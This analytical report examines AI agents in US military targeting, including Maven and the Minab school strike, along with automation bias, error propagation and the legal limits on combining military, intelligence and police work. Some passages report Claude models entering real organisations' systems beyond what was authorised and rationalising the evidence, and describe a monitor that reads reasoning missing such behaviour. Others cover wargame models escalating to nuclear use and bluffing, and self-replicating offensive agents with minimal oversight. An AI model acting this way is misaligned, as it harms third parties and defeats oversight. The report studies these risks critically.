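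| Human practice: which routines does it disrupt? | The conversation in which a naval officer asked an analyst to defend a match |

Evidence from civilian agents favours CSIS on the main point. Wang and colleagues collected 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure, such as an agent exceeding what its user thought they had delegated. All 12 occurred both where people took part in each contribution and where the agent led the work. What people could know, see, stop or undo depended critically on how the agent was deployed, and the same model could fail differently under different arrangements. The incidents come mostly from press reports about commercial products, so they are weak evidence of how often military agents would fail. Wang and colleagues counted an arrangement as high autonomy if the human only delegated the task, approved the agent's proposals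 or observed the results. By that standard, a system that gives a commander a list of options to pick from is highly autonomous, even though it fires no weapons.

If arrangements matter this much, Davidovic's categorical claim should become conditional, because the same fusion agent might be acceptable in a staff that challenges its output but not in one that approves whatever it produces. The relational view also has a weakness. CSIS says that when things go wrong, responsibility is spread across the designers, commanders and institutions involved, but spreading it that widely can leave nobody responsible. The accountability question guards against this only if an official has to answer it by naming a person.

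CSIS recommends that US defence agencies classify every new agentic programme in this way, and that vendors supply a capability sheet for each system, which evaluators would use to decide how rigorously to test it. Agents with high autonomy and access to critical systems would undergo demanding scenarios, red teaming and exercises with the staff who will use them. Evaluators could test advisory tools with low autonomy less. Davidovic's argument implies that this lighter testing is dangerous, because a fusion agent that only advises may do more to determine who dies than the weapon that carries out the strike. The six questions also don't directly cover what evidence a system leaves out, where the discarded reports go and who can retrieve them, so a capability sheet for the strait system could be complete without mentioning the port log.

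## What commanders can see and check in practice

An officer who approves an AI system's recommendations may be unable to see evidence that the software left out. The officer may also have too many recommendations to check in the time available, and it may be that nobody has a full list of the agents that produced them. Each problem needs its own remedy. Extra reviewers, for instance, would shorten a backlog but would not give the officer access to the omitted evidence.

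Most of the public evidence comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, in which US planners relied heavily on Maven. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that senior officials said Maven fused data, identified priority targets and helped choose weapons for them. Defense One (2026) reported that Pentagon policy still required humans to select every target. As officials describe it, Maven worked across several functions but had less freedom to act than the agents in the strait example.

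### Evidence the reviewer never receives

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. The building was once part of a neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an arm of Iran's military. Sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. By 2026, public satellite imagery showed that civilians were using the building.

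The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the campaign, had created the coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied.

An analyst recorded the change in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation recounted in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times, yet nobody updated the database, a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entry. Congress's auditors had flagged its deficiencies in 2020. An officer checking the target in February could have read its entire record and found nothing wrong. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes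 that reviewers who did not compare old satellite pictures with current ones had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

Minab fits Davidovic's argument that a final approval is not in itself a judgment about the target. The analyst's note stayed out of sight because nobody had connected two pieces of software, not because an agent filtered it out. Data fusion is supposed to fix this weakness of separate tools. In the strait example, the agent reads the contradictory port log and then discounts it. In both cases, the person approving sees a target with no visible objection to it. Connecting more databases might have saved the school, but it would not help in the strait example, where the agent already has the port log.

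Adding human approvals helps less when every approver relies on the same information. Defense One describes the usual planning sequence. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A weapons specialist then matches munitions to targets, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff turn the plan into orders. Everyone after the intelligence staff depends on the information they compiled. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* argues that human oversight is plausible when people have independent inputs, but may be illusory when they rely on the same inputs as the machine.

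Combining functions can make this dependence worse. Air Force Times reports that Claude, the Anthropic language model inside Maven, ranked targets and also drafted legal justifications for strikes. If the draft relies on the same outdated record as the target, a lawyer who reads it learns nothing new about the building.

Three sources told CNN, however, that senior officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If they are right, some officials knew the records in general were old, even if nobody told them about this building. US doctrine also has an optional step, target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a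 campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it.

### AI's part in the Minab strike

The error in the military's records is more certain than the extent of the software's contribution. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises the most detailed account, which comes from Bloomberg, whose sources took part in the Pentagon's internal review. Military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

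Semafor's sources, however, blamed humans rather than AI. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a person made the decision. In March The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command had declined to say whether AI had any role. The extent of software involvement on the first day is also unclear. The Decoder reports that Maven and Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets, while the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes the Washington Post as saying "hundreds".

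The legal scholar Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, places Minab in a series of US targeting mistakes that includes two strikes in Afghanistan. One killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and the other killed ten civilians in 2021. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives AI a larger role. It accepts that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but argues that AI carried it into operational decisions faster and left fewer opportunities to verify it.

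These accounts are mostly compatible. The mistake in the record came first, Maven passed it on, and people failed to catch it. Nobody outside the investigation can tell whether planners without Maven would have caught it, but there is some reason to think they would not have. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reports that US forces worked from a long-standing target list in the first 24 hours, and a slower staff would have inherited the same outdated entry. Opinio Juris's argument depends on whether Maven reduced the time spent on verification or only the time spent on clerical work.

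The official findings might settle this, but the Pentagon had not published them by 23 October. According to KEYT, an official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, but press accounts differ on which one. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) quotes a finding of indiscriminate attacks, whereas EconoTimes quotes one of directing an attack at a civilian object. A State Department official told CNN that the Trump administration did not find the UN report credible.

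### How long a check takes

CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 6 April, the 38th day of the war, lists more than 13,000 targets struck, an average of about 342 a day.

If one person spent ten minutes reviewing each target, the reviews would take 57 person-hours a day. The table extends the calculation to longer reviews and to the first day, when US forces struck over 1,000 targets. The number of people is based on eight-hour shifts with no breaks.

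| Review time per target | Average day (342 targets) | First day (1,000 targets) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 57 hours, about 7 people | 167 hours, about 21 people |
| 30 minutes | 171 hours, about 21 people | 500 hours, about 63 people |
| 1 hour | 342 hours, about 43 people | 1,000 hours, 125 people |

Seven people is a small team for a headquarters fighting a major war, so proper review at this pace may have been possible, but only if someone planned and staffed it. The Pentagon has not disclosed how many reviewers it had or how long they spent on each target.

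The real burden could be heavier or lighter than the table suggests. The official count covers targets that US forces struck, so it leaves out any that reviewers examined and rejected. But planners could have checked most of the long-standing list unhurriedly before the war. They could not do this for what General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called dynamic targets, which emerged in real time. LatestLY reported that Caine counted more than 4,000 of these, or about 105 a day, one every 14 minutes. Time pressure would have been worst for these targets, since a long review might have let a missile launcher escape.

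Staffing also matters more as software speeds up the preparation. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts the first day's total at ten times what was possible before Maven. If a headquarters strikes ten times as many targets with the same number of reviewers, each target gets a tenth of the attention. Qualified people also appear to have been scarce. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, once led Project Maven, the programme from which the system grew. He told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career over two decades and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

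According to RTÉ, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI tools could turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. The speed makes the assurance about human decisions less comforting. An analyst who spent hours assembling a target list had to open images and reports, and did some checking as a by-product. When software assembles the list in minutes, that checking is lost unless someone adds it as a separate task. Commanders could use the time that Maven saves for this checking, but they would have to choose verification over more targets.

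Checking the software's intermediate work is far less realistic than checking its recommendations. Maven at one point used about 20 billion tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) in a day, according to a Pentagon spokesperson quoted in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about a million hours to read a day's worth. Much of that text is probably repetitive or harmless, but the figure supports Davidovic's doubt that people could follow each step.

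Congress discussed the problem of speed at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to ensure manual control over AI-enabled decisions. The warning is plausible, and Congress could test it by asking the Pentagon for the unpublished review times and staffing figures.

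### Over-reliance on the machine's advice

Even a reviewer with enough time may defer to the software because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice over other evidence, including one's own judgment. Bloomberg reported that some Central Command staff trusted Maven too much during a real campaign, but the report relies on anonymous sources and does not measure how common the problem was.

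The most relevant experiments date from 2024 and did not test soldiers. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had students and online volunteers play the operator of an armed drone. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or allies, then saw one again without its mark and had to say whether it was an enemy or an ally. A robot then gave its answer, and participants could change theirs before deciding whether to fire. The robot's answers were random. Participants were right about 70 per cent of the time at first, but they reversed themselves in most cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell to about 50 per cent.

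Participants would have scored 50 per cent by guessing, so the advice wiped out everything they had learned from looking. The task was designed to leave people unsure of what they had seen. A trained analyst with a clear image might be better able to resist such advice, although a target that emerges in real time can also leave an analyst unsure.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers behave similarly, a short introductory course could be worse than none, because it might make them familiar enough with the system to trust it but not to recognise its mistakes.

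Deferring to a machine is a mistake only when the machine is less reliable than the person on the point in question. According to 2024 figures reported by Air Force Times, Maven recognised objects with about 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, but these figures are too old to describe the system that US forces used in Iran. Better recognition would not have been enough at Minab, because the record gave the wrong purpose for the building. The software could have identified the building perfectly and still recommended it as a target.

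### Agents missing from the list

A commander can question a recommendation only after learning which software produced it. This was easy with the Patriot because the battery had one computer. It is harder with the department's several hundred thousand agents. The intelligence security official who spoke to Defense One thought these agents were nearly impossible to govern, but was enthusiastic about letting people build their own.

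The spread extends beyond office work. Breaking Defense reports that Maven includes tools that let amateurs build applications and even semi-autonomous agents for routine tasks, although the Pentagon declined to give examples from the war. Because Maven also holds the target lists, an agent built this way could affect targeting even if no one had classed it as a targeting system.

Suppose a lieutenant in the strait task force builds an agent to summarise the night's intercepted messages and shares it with the watch. Another officer's agent starts using the summaries because they are shorter than the originals. The lieutenant then moves to a new post, and the summarising agent keeps leaving out messages in a dialect it handles badly. Months later, the commander receives three options for a freighter that depend on a summary written two steps earlier, and has no reason to ask about it.

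Military staffs have long relied on private spreadsheets that appear in no inventory, and some have surely misled commanders. An AI agent can do more damage because it may have permission to change things. In Defense One, Illia Pashkov, who founded an AI company and edits a publication about agents, described how one firm's agent wiped a live database. He saw the danger in a confident agent with no restraints, no log of its actions, and no human responsible for the decision.

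The evidence for this problem is thinner than for the other two. It is mainly a forecast by one anonymous official, who was talking about governing agents and tracking their performance, not about whether a list of them exists. The Pentagon has published totals for the agents built on GenAI.mil, so it is possible to count them there. A useful list would also have to name each agent's owner, the data it can reach and the other agents that depend on it. The software platforms on which users build the agents could collect much of this automatically. Finding out whether half a million agents work well is harder.

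### What a better display could show

Supporters of integration can fairly cite Minab as evidence. The analyst's note existed, the school had a years-long online presence, and current satellite imagery showed what the building was, but a human staff failed to put these together. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. Software could run that comparison on all 13,000 targets every morning, which no human staff could do.

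Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, argues that people and machines both make mistakes when they work alone, and that each can check the other. Palantir says Maven offers a live, synchronised view of the battlespace, which could give commanders the wider picture that the Patriot crew lacked.

These are good reasons to connect data but weaker reasons to give an agent broad authority. A tool that compared the target list with public maps would have one function, and testers could check it against buildings whose use they already knew. It could work without the authority to rank targets, move satellites or draft legal advice. It would also provide a check independent of the target database, which a second agent reading the same database could not.

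What commanders can check also depends on what the display shows. The imagery behind the Minab target was seven years old, according to The Decoder, which cites the New York Times. A screen that showed the date of the latest image beside each target, and marked any source that conflicted with the recommendation, would have given reviewers a reason to stop. A screen with only a confidence score would have left out both details. The Pentagon's announcement of Agent Network promises "clearly presented options", which could mean either kind of screen.

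Reviewing flagged targets would also take time, but perhaps less than checking every target equally. If an automated comparison flagged one target in twenty, reviewers in a campaign like the one in Iran would have about 17 flagged targets a day. Spending half an hour on each would take eight and a half hours, roughly one person's shift, while spending ten minutes on every target would take seven people. The comparison would be a useful way to save time only if it caught most of the errors, so reviewers would still have to examine a random sample of the targets it passed.

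## How an error in one function spreads to others

In the strait example, an agent treats the port log as out of date and concludes that the freighter was at sea on the night in question. If the log was right, the satellite watches an innocent ship for the afternoon, the cyber team applies for access to an innocent company's records, and the police receive a draft file on the owner. An intelligence officer using separate tools could make the same mistake, but the people handling the other tasks would each have a chance to question it before acting.

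Errors can spread through a system with broad authority in three ways. Later steps can reuse a false finding as if it were established. A single model that performs several functions can have the same weakness in all of them. Agents can also react to one another, so that each response prompts the next. Apart from the Minab strike, most of the public evidence comes from tests and games.

### A false finding that later steps reuse

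A false finding can spread further when the software drops the uncertainty attached to it. Suppose the first agent reports an 80 per cent match, and the agent drafting the police file leaves out the score and writes that the freighter carried arms. A week later, another agent searches for information on the freight company, finds the police file and counts it as a second source, although the file rests on the same match. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting, and it was a problem for them long before AI. A network of agents can do it in minutes without anyone reading the file.

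The more steps a task has, the more chances there are for an error. Suppose a task takes twenty steps, each step is right 99 per cent of the time, and the steps fail independently. Suppose also that one failure spoils the result and nothing later corrects it. The chance that all twenty steps succeed is 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent, so nearly one task in five fails. If each step is right 95 per cent of the time, only about 36 per cent of tasks succeed.

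These assumptions are pessimistic, because some errors do no harm and later steps catch others. If the system corrected half of its errors, the success rate would rise from 82 to about 90 per cent. The same calculation applies to people who pass files from desk to desk, so it is an argument against long chains of steps of any kind.

The least realistic assumption is that errors are independent. When one false finding causes several later ones, errors cluster. More than 82 per cent of tasks then have no errors, but the tasks that fail contain several errors that are consistent with one another. A reviewer who compared the police file with the boarding request would find that they matched, and might take that as evidence that both are correct.

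A false statement about an AI model's setting can lead to real harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. Each exercise, built by an outside partner, asked a model to retrieve a secret piece of text from a fictional target. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products, and each run lasted 10 to 34 hours. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

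Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the incidents in July. At the time, the company thought the models had attacked real targets because they mistook the targets for part of the simulation, but by September it had concluded that this explanation was too simple. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from several points in the incident, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the two shared a name and the company's systems were reachable. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

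Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. This matters for oversight because a correction that would fix a simple false belief may not help if the model explains it away. An agent ordered to find smugglers could similarly be inclined to discount the port log. This conduct does not require a misconfigured test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate UK government test that had deliberately given it internet access.

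The incidents are limited evidence about military systems. Each run involved one copy of a model doing one kind of work, so the incidents show an error persisting through hours of activity but not spreading from one function to another. Serious cases also seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no others as bad, although only 9.2 million showed enough sign of internet access to need a closer look. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

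### The same weakness in every function

A flaw in the Patriot's classification software could affect every battery that ran it, but only in air defence. A language model can do several jobs, and the same flaw can affect more than one of them. In Maven, for example, a weakness in how Claude reads old records could affect both how it ranks targets and the legal justifications it drafts for striking them.

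Organisations usually guard against error by adding checks, but a check adds less protection the more often it fails at the same time as the others. Suppose five checks each miss an error one time in ten. If they fail independently, all five miss it one time in 100,000. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, reading the same evidence, all five may miss it one time in ten, even though an organisation chart would still show five approvals.

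Real checks fall somewhere between these extremes. The middle rows of the table assume that the misses the checks do not share are independent.

| Share of each check's misses common to all five | How often all five miss the error |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 |
| One tenth | About 1 in 100 |
| Half | About 1 in 20 |
| All | 1 in 10 |

Even a small overlap in the errors that checks miss removes most of the benefit of having several. Five checks that share a tenth of their misses do no better than two independent ones. Human reviewers also miss some of the same errors, because they attend the same courses and, as at Minab, read the same files. A fair comparison should therefore measure how much more the software's misses overlap than the human reviewers' did.

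In the Claude incidents, Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs, so in this case repetition reproduced the mistake. A monitor that relies on an agent's own account of its work can also repeat the agent's error. Anthropic tested whether its monitoring tools would have caught the incidents and found that one type, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because that reasoning led it to classify the setting as simulated. The company's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

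More encouragingly, fresh copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system when Anthropic showed them individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the hours of work that had come before. Much of the model's failure to notice these signs therefore came from what it had already read and written during the task. Five copies that read the same summary provide little more than a single check, but a copy given only the port log, without the theory about the freighter, might provide a useful second opinion.

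An enemy can also deliberately cause many failures at once. In DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026), an Army official worried that many vulnerable agents would give adversaries more to attack. An opponent who found wording that misled one agent could plant it wherever copies of that agent would read it. Failure rates measured in ordinary use would then be poor predictors of failure rates during an attack.

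### Agents that react to one another

In the strait, each agent's output changes the information the others receive. The message agent flags the freighter, so another agent points a satellite at it. The extra pictures are more likely to show something odd, such as sailors pulling a tarpaulin over the deck, and the suspicion score rises. A patrol ship moves closer, and the frightened captain switches off the freighter's position transmitter, which fits the system's working definition of a smuggler. The system has helped to cause the behavior it treats as evidence, even though no component has malfunctioned.

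The loop can extend to another country. A neighbouring navy's software might detect the patrol and recommend that the navy send its own ships. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, argue that autonomous systems built for speed can fall into cycles of action and reaction that escalate beyond human control, especially when the adversary has such systems too. They point out that human commanders are valuable partly because they can change the pace. Their essay contains no data, but researchers have looked for similar cycles in games where language models play governments.

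In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, of King's College London, cites two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

Payne's own experiment was longer and more elaborate. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Each side announced an intention and then chose its real action in private, so it could bluff.

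Under the rule most relevant to how errors spread, the game had a small chance of replacing a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. The model learned that this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the action and could not tell it from a deliberate move. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and some models took advantage of the confusion. After one accident, Gemini wrote that its opponent now overestimated its willingness to take risks, and planned to use that impression to secure territory.

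Three moves in the experiment reached full-scale nuclear war. Gemini chose one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose extreme but lesser nuclear moves, and the accident rule raised them to the maximum. These accidents did so much damage because GPT-5.2 was already near the top of the escalation ladder, whereas a random escalation does little damage when a player is sending diplomatic protests.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Across 268 nuclear moves, opponents de-escalated in response only a quarter of the time. When Claude played against a copy of itself, the game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played cautiously enough for their game to last all 40 turns.

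Three different companies trained the models, yet none of the models ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Buying from several suppliers may therefore not provide independent checks. The models differed in other ways. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games, mostly through passivity, but won six of the eight that had a deadline. A staff that had used it only for planning without time pressure would have had a poor idea of how it behaves as a deadline approaches.

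These games are weak evidence about real conduct. There were only twenty-one, and a result such as six wins in eight could easily change with a few more games. Payne had no human players for comparison. The instructions gave the leaders personalities, one of them unpredictable, and every game ended with a winner, which may have made concessions look pointless. Deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. All three models now have stronger successors. Typing a nuclear strike into a game is also very different from ordering one, but the Claude incidents make that difference less reassuring, because Mythos 5 took harmful actions on the live internet while writing that its surroundings were simulated.

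A system that prepares options, such as Agent Network, could leave every concession off the list it gives a commander. The commander would still choose freely from that list, and might not notice that the concessions were missing. This danger is more plausible than a machine acting as head of state.

### ECHOTRIBBLE

The US Army is planning a system in which all three kinds of spread could occur together. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports, from documents obtained by The Intercept, that Army Cyber Command wants agents that can move through an adversary's computer networks, identify targets and "neutralize" them. According to a document for contractors, the programme, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, focuses mainly on offensive missions, and neutralising a target could mean disabling it, temporarily or completely, or deleting it.

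*US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes an official web page saying the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", including on systems with no network connection. In an example from the Army's slides, the software arrives on a laptop, finds other devices nearby and makes copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. Companies submitted 65 proposals, and the organisers picked one on 8 October without naming the winner. The slides put delivery of a prototype around 23 November, about six months after work starts, which looked optimistic because the programme still had no contract in October.

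ECHOTRIBBLE would operate in one domain, but the same software would search for targets, identify them and attack them, jobs that an army could give to different people. If the first copy misidentified a target, it could pass the mistake to the copies it made, which would all share its weaknesses. Defenders might also run agents that would react to the attack. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*, the agents would keep their reports to a minimum, so commanders might learn of an error only after it had spread. This analysis is a reading of the plans, since no test results are public.

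The harm could also reach civilians. Hyrum Anderson, who heads an AI security company, asked whether an agent might pass through an American water utility that the enemy was using as a staging post and shut it down too. Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's report, quotes the question and notes that Army Cyber Command did not answer The Intercept's questions about safeguards. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems such a mandate was "incredibly dangerous".

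The Army reports a better record with the agents that work inside its own network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October that none of its agents "have strayed to this point", DefenseScoop reported. In DefenseScoop's August article *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*, he said that humans were still responsible for all risk. The agents begin in a closed test environment, and people check their work and retrain them before they start the next task. Eubank plans to loosen the restrictions gradually as the agents learn. This is a sensible way to stop errors from spreading, but it requires regular contact between people and agents. ECHOTRIBBLE's agents would work inside enemy systems, some of them disconnected, and would communicate as little as possible.

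The Army wants such agents because adversaries already have them. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that AI agents carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a 2025 espionage campaign, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, against about 30 targets. The report also warns that self-sustaining rogue agents could be extremely difficult to detect and counter, though it calls this more speculative than the risks from people using agents as tools.

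### When a joined system catches the error

Separate offices can each hold information that is consistent but incomplete, so nobody sees a contradiction until someone combines it. In the older version of the strait case, the naval officer might never have heard of the port log. In a real case, the analyst's note about the Minab school never reached the target database. Annett and Giordano oppose letting agents drive military command, but even they find the promise of software that connects scattered sources and reveals patterns analysts miss "certainly compelling".

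Corrections can also spread through a joined system. Once the harbour master confirms that the freighter was in dock, the software could withdraw the match from the police file, the cyber request and the satellite schedule together, whereas separate offices may go on using their old copies for years. To withdraw the match everywhere, the system needs a record of which conclusions rest on which sources, and many summaries leave that out. It also has to receive the correction before anyone acts, because withdrawing the match cannot undo the harm if a boarding party has already opened fire.

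The benefit therefore depends on whether the system reports a conflict between its sources or resolves it on its own. If it reports the conflict, someone has a reason to call the harbour. Suppose the system flags 100 ships at 80 per cent confidence and the score is accurate, so that 20 of the ships are innocent. If the harbour's records would clear 18 of those 20, the calls would leave two innocent ships on the list, whereas asking the same agent to recheck the same evidence could leave all 20.

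## When military and police functions share one system

If an innocent freighter stays on the navy's list, a boarding party may delay it for an afternoon. The consequences for its owner could be much worse, because one of the agents in the strait example also drafts a file for the police, who can make an arrest. Once police use the system, even a correct finding can be a problem, because the state may have had no right to collect the information for that purpose or to use it against that person.

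### Why states keep soldiers, spies and police apart

Soldiers in a war may attack enemy fighters simply for being on the other side. Police may use force only when a person's conduct makes it necessary, and must bring anyone they arrest before a judge. Intelligence services collect widely and in secret, often from foreigners who will never find out. Police usually need specific grounds for a search, which a defendant can challenge in court. A country can tolerate spies reading a great many messages and police making arrests partly because neither can do both. A system that serves both can be used to get around the limits on each.

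Americans have distrusted soldiers acting as police since the Revolution, when British troops enforcing colonial laws increased resistance to the crown, according to Brookings. The main statute restricting the practice today is the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, named after the group of citizens a sheriff could summon for help. The Act makes it a crime to wilfully use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly authorises it.

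The Posse Comitatus Act has wide exceptions. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, lists several in its opinion *Whether the Posse Comitatus Act Prohibits Military Personnel from Making Arrests* (2026). They include the Insurrection Act, help with some drug enforcement, and actions that serve a "military purpose", such as investigating crimes on a base. The Brennan Center's *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained* adds that the Act does not bind the Coast Guard and binds the National Guard only while it is in federal service.

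The opinion also shows that the line between military and police work can move without a change in the statute. Since April 2025 the government has put six areas of federal land near the Mexican border under military control. Because these areas count as military property, soldiers may arrest trespassers inside them. The Office concluded that soldiers may also follow trespassers out and arrest them just beyond the boundary, even though some of the areas are mostly empty land with a few signs. It denied that this gives the military "free license to enforce civil law", and gave no opinion on arrests far from the boundary.

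The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 also limits domestic spying. It generally requires the government to show a special court probable cause that a target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate order for each one. This also swept in messages from Americans who wrote to those foreigners, so the law restricted how agencies could search the collection, with extra rules for the FBI because it is also a police agency. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but that surveillance can continue for up to a year under court orders reportedly issued in March. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) reports that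 two senior Democrats were pushing in November to renew the power before the new Congress sat.

Judges disagree about whether searching this material for information about an American requires a warrant. According to Brookings, a federal appeals court in 2019 and a district judge in December 2024 supported requiring one, but the special surveillance court rejected that view. The FBI, the immigration and border agencies and the Pentagon can also avoid needing a warrant for location data by buying it instead of demanding it from a company, according to a senator's speech in the Congressional Record (2026).

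German law deals more directly with the reuse of data. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 16 February 2023* treat automated analysis of stored data as an interference with the rights of everyone whose data the police process. How strong a justification the police need depends partly on how intrusively the state collected the data and whether the police are using it for a new purpose. On this basis, the court struck down police data-analysis laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg. According to the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil liberties group, the laws left it unclear which sources the police could search, how much data they could use and for what purpose. The court gave Hesse, whose police use a Palantir platform, time to rewrite its law.

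American law, by contrast, mostly regulates how the government obtains data and who makes the arrest, though the rules on searching Section 702 data are an exception. If an agent drew new conclusions from old data, that step would therefore trigger a legal test in Germany but might not in the United States.

### From an intercepted message to a police file

If the near shore of the strait is American and the freighter's owner is a US citizen, the task force can come close to spying on the owner and having the navy do police work, without anyone on the task force deciding to do either.

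An intelligence agency intercepts messages from a shipping clerk, which it may do because the clerk is a foreigner abroad. One message mentions the owner. An AI agent summarises the exchange and stores the summary in the system's memory, next to port logs and satellite images. Weeks later, the agent that drafts the police file uses that memory. If an FBI employee had searched the intercepted messages for the owner's name, the rules on such searches would have applied. No employee did, and it is unclear whether an agent's recall of a stored summary counts as a search. The engineers who built the memory may have settled this without realising it when they chose which operations to log.

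The police also receive the 80 per cent score. The system calculated it to decide where to point a satellite, and even a low score is useful for that because a wasted photograph does little harm. A sensor manager might reasonably photograph every ship that scores 20 per cent or more. But if the police arrested the owners of ships that scored only 20 per cent, four in five of those arrested would be innocent even if the scores were accurate. An officer who is told that a ship is "of interest" needs to know what that label was meant to indicate.

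The file then includes the statement that the owner "has links to arms shipments". That statement could come from an intercepted message, location data from a broker or a harbour officer's notebook, and different rules apply to each. Software can attach a source and a legal authority to every item it stores, so losing this information is partly a design failure. The problem is harder when a model has written a paragraph from forty items, because someone then has to decide which of the items' restrictions apply to the paragraph.

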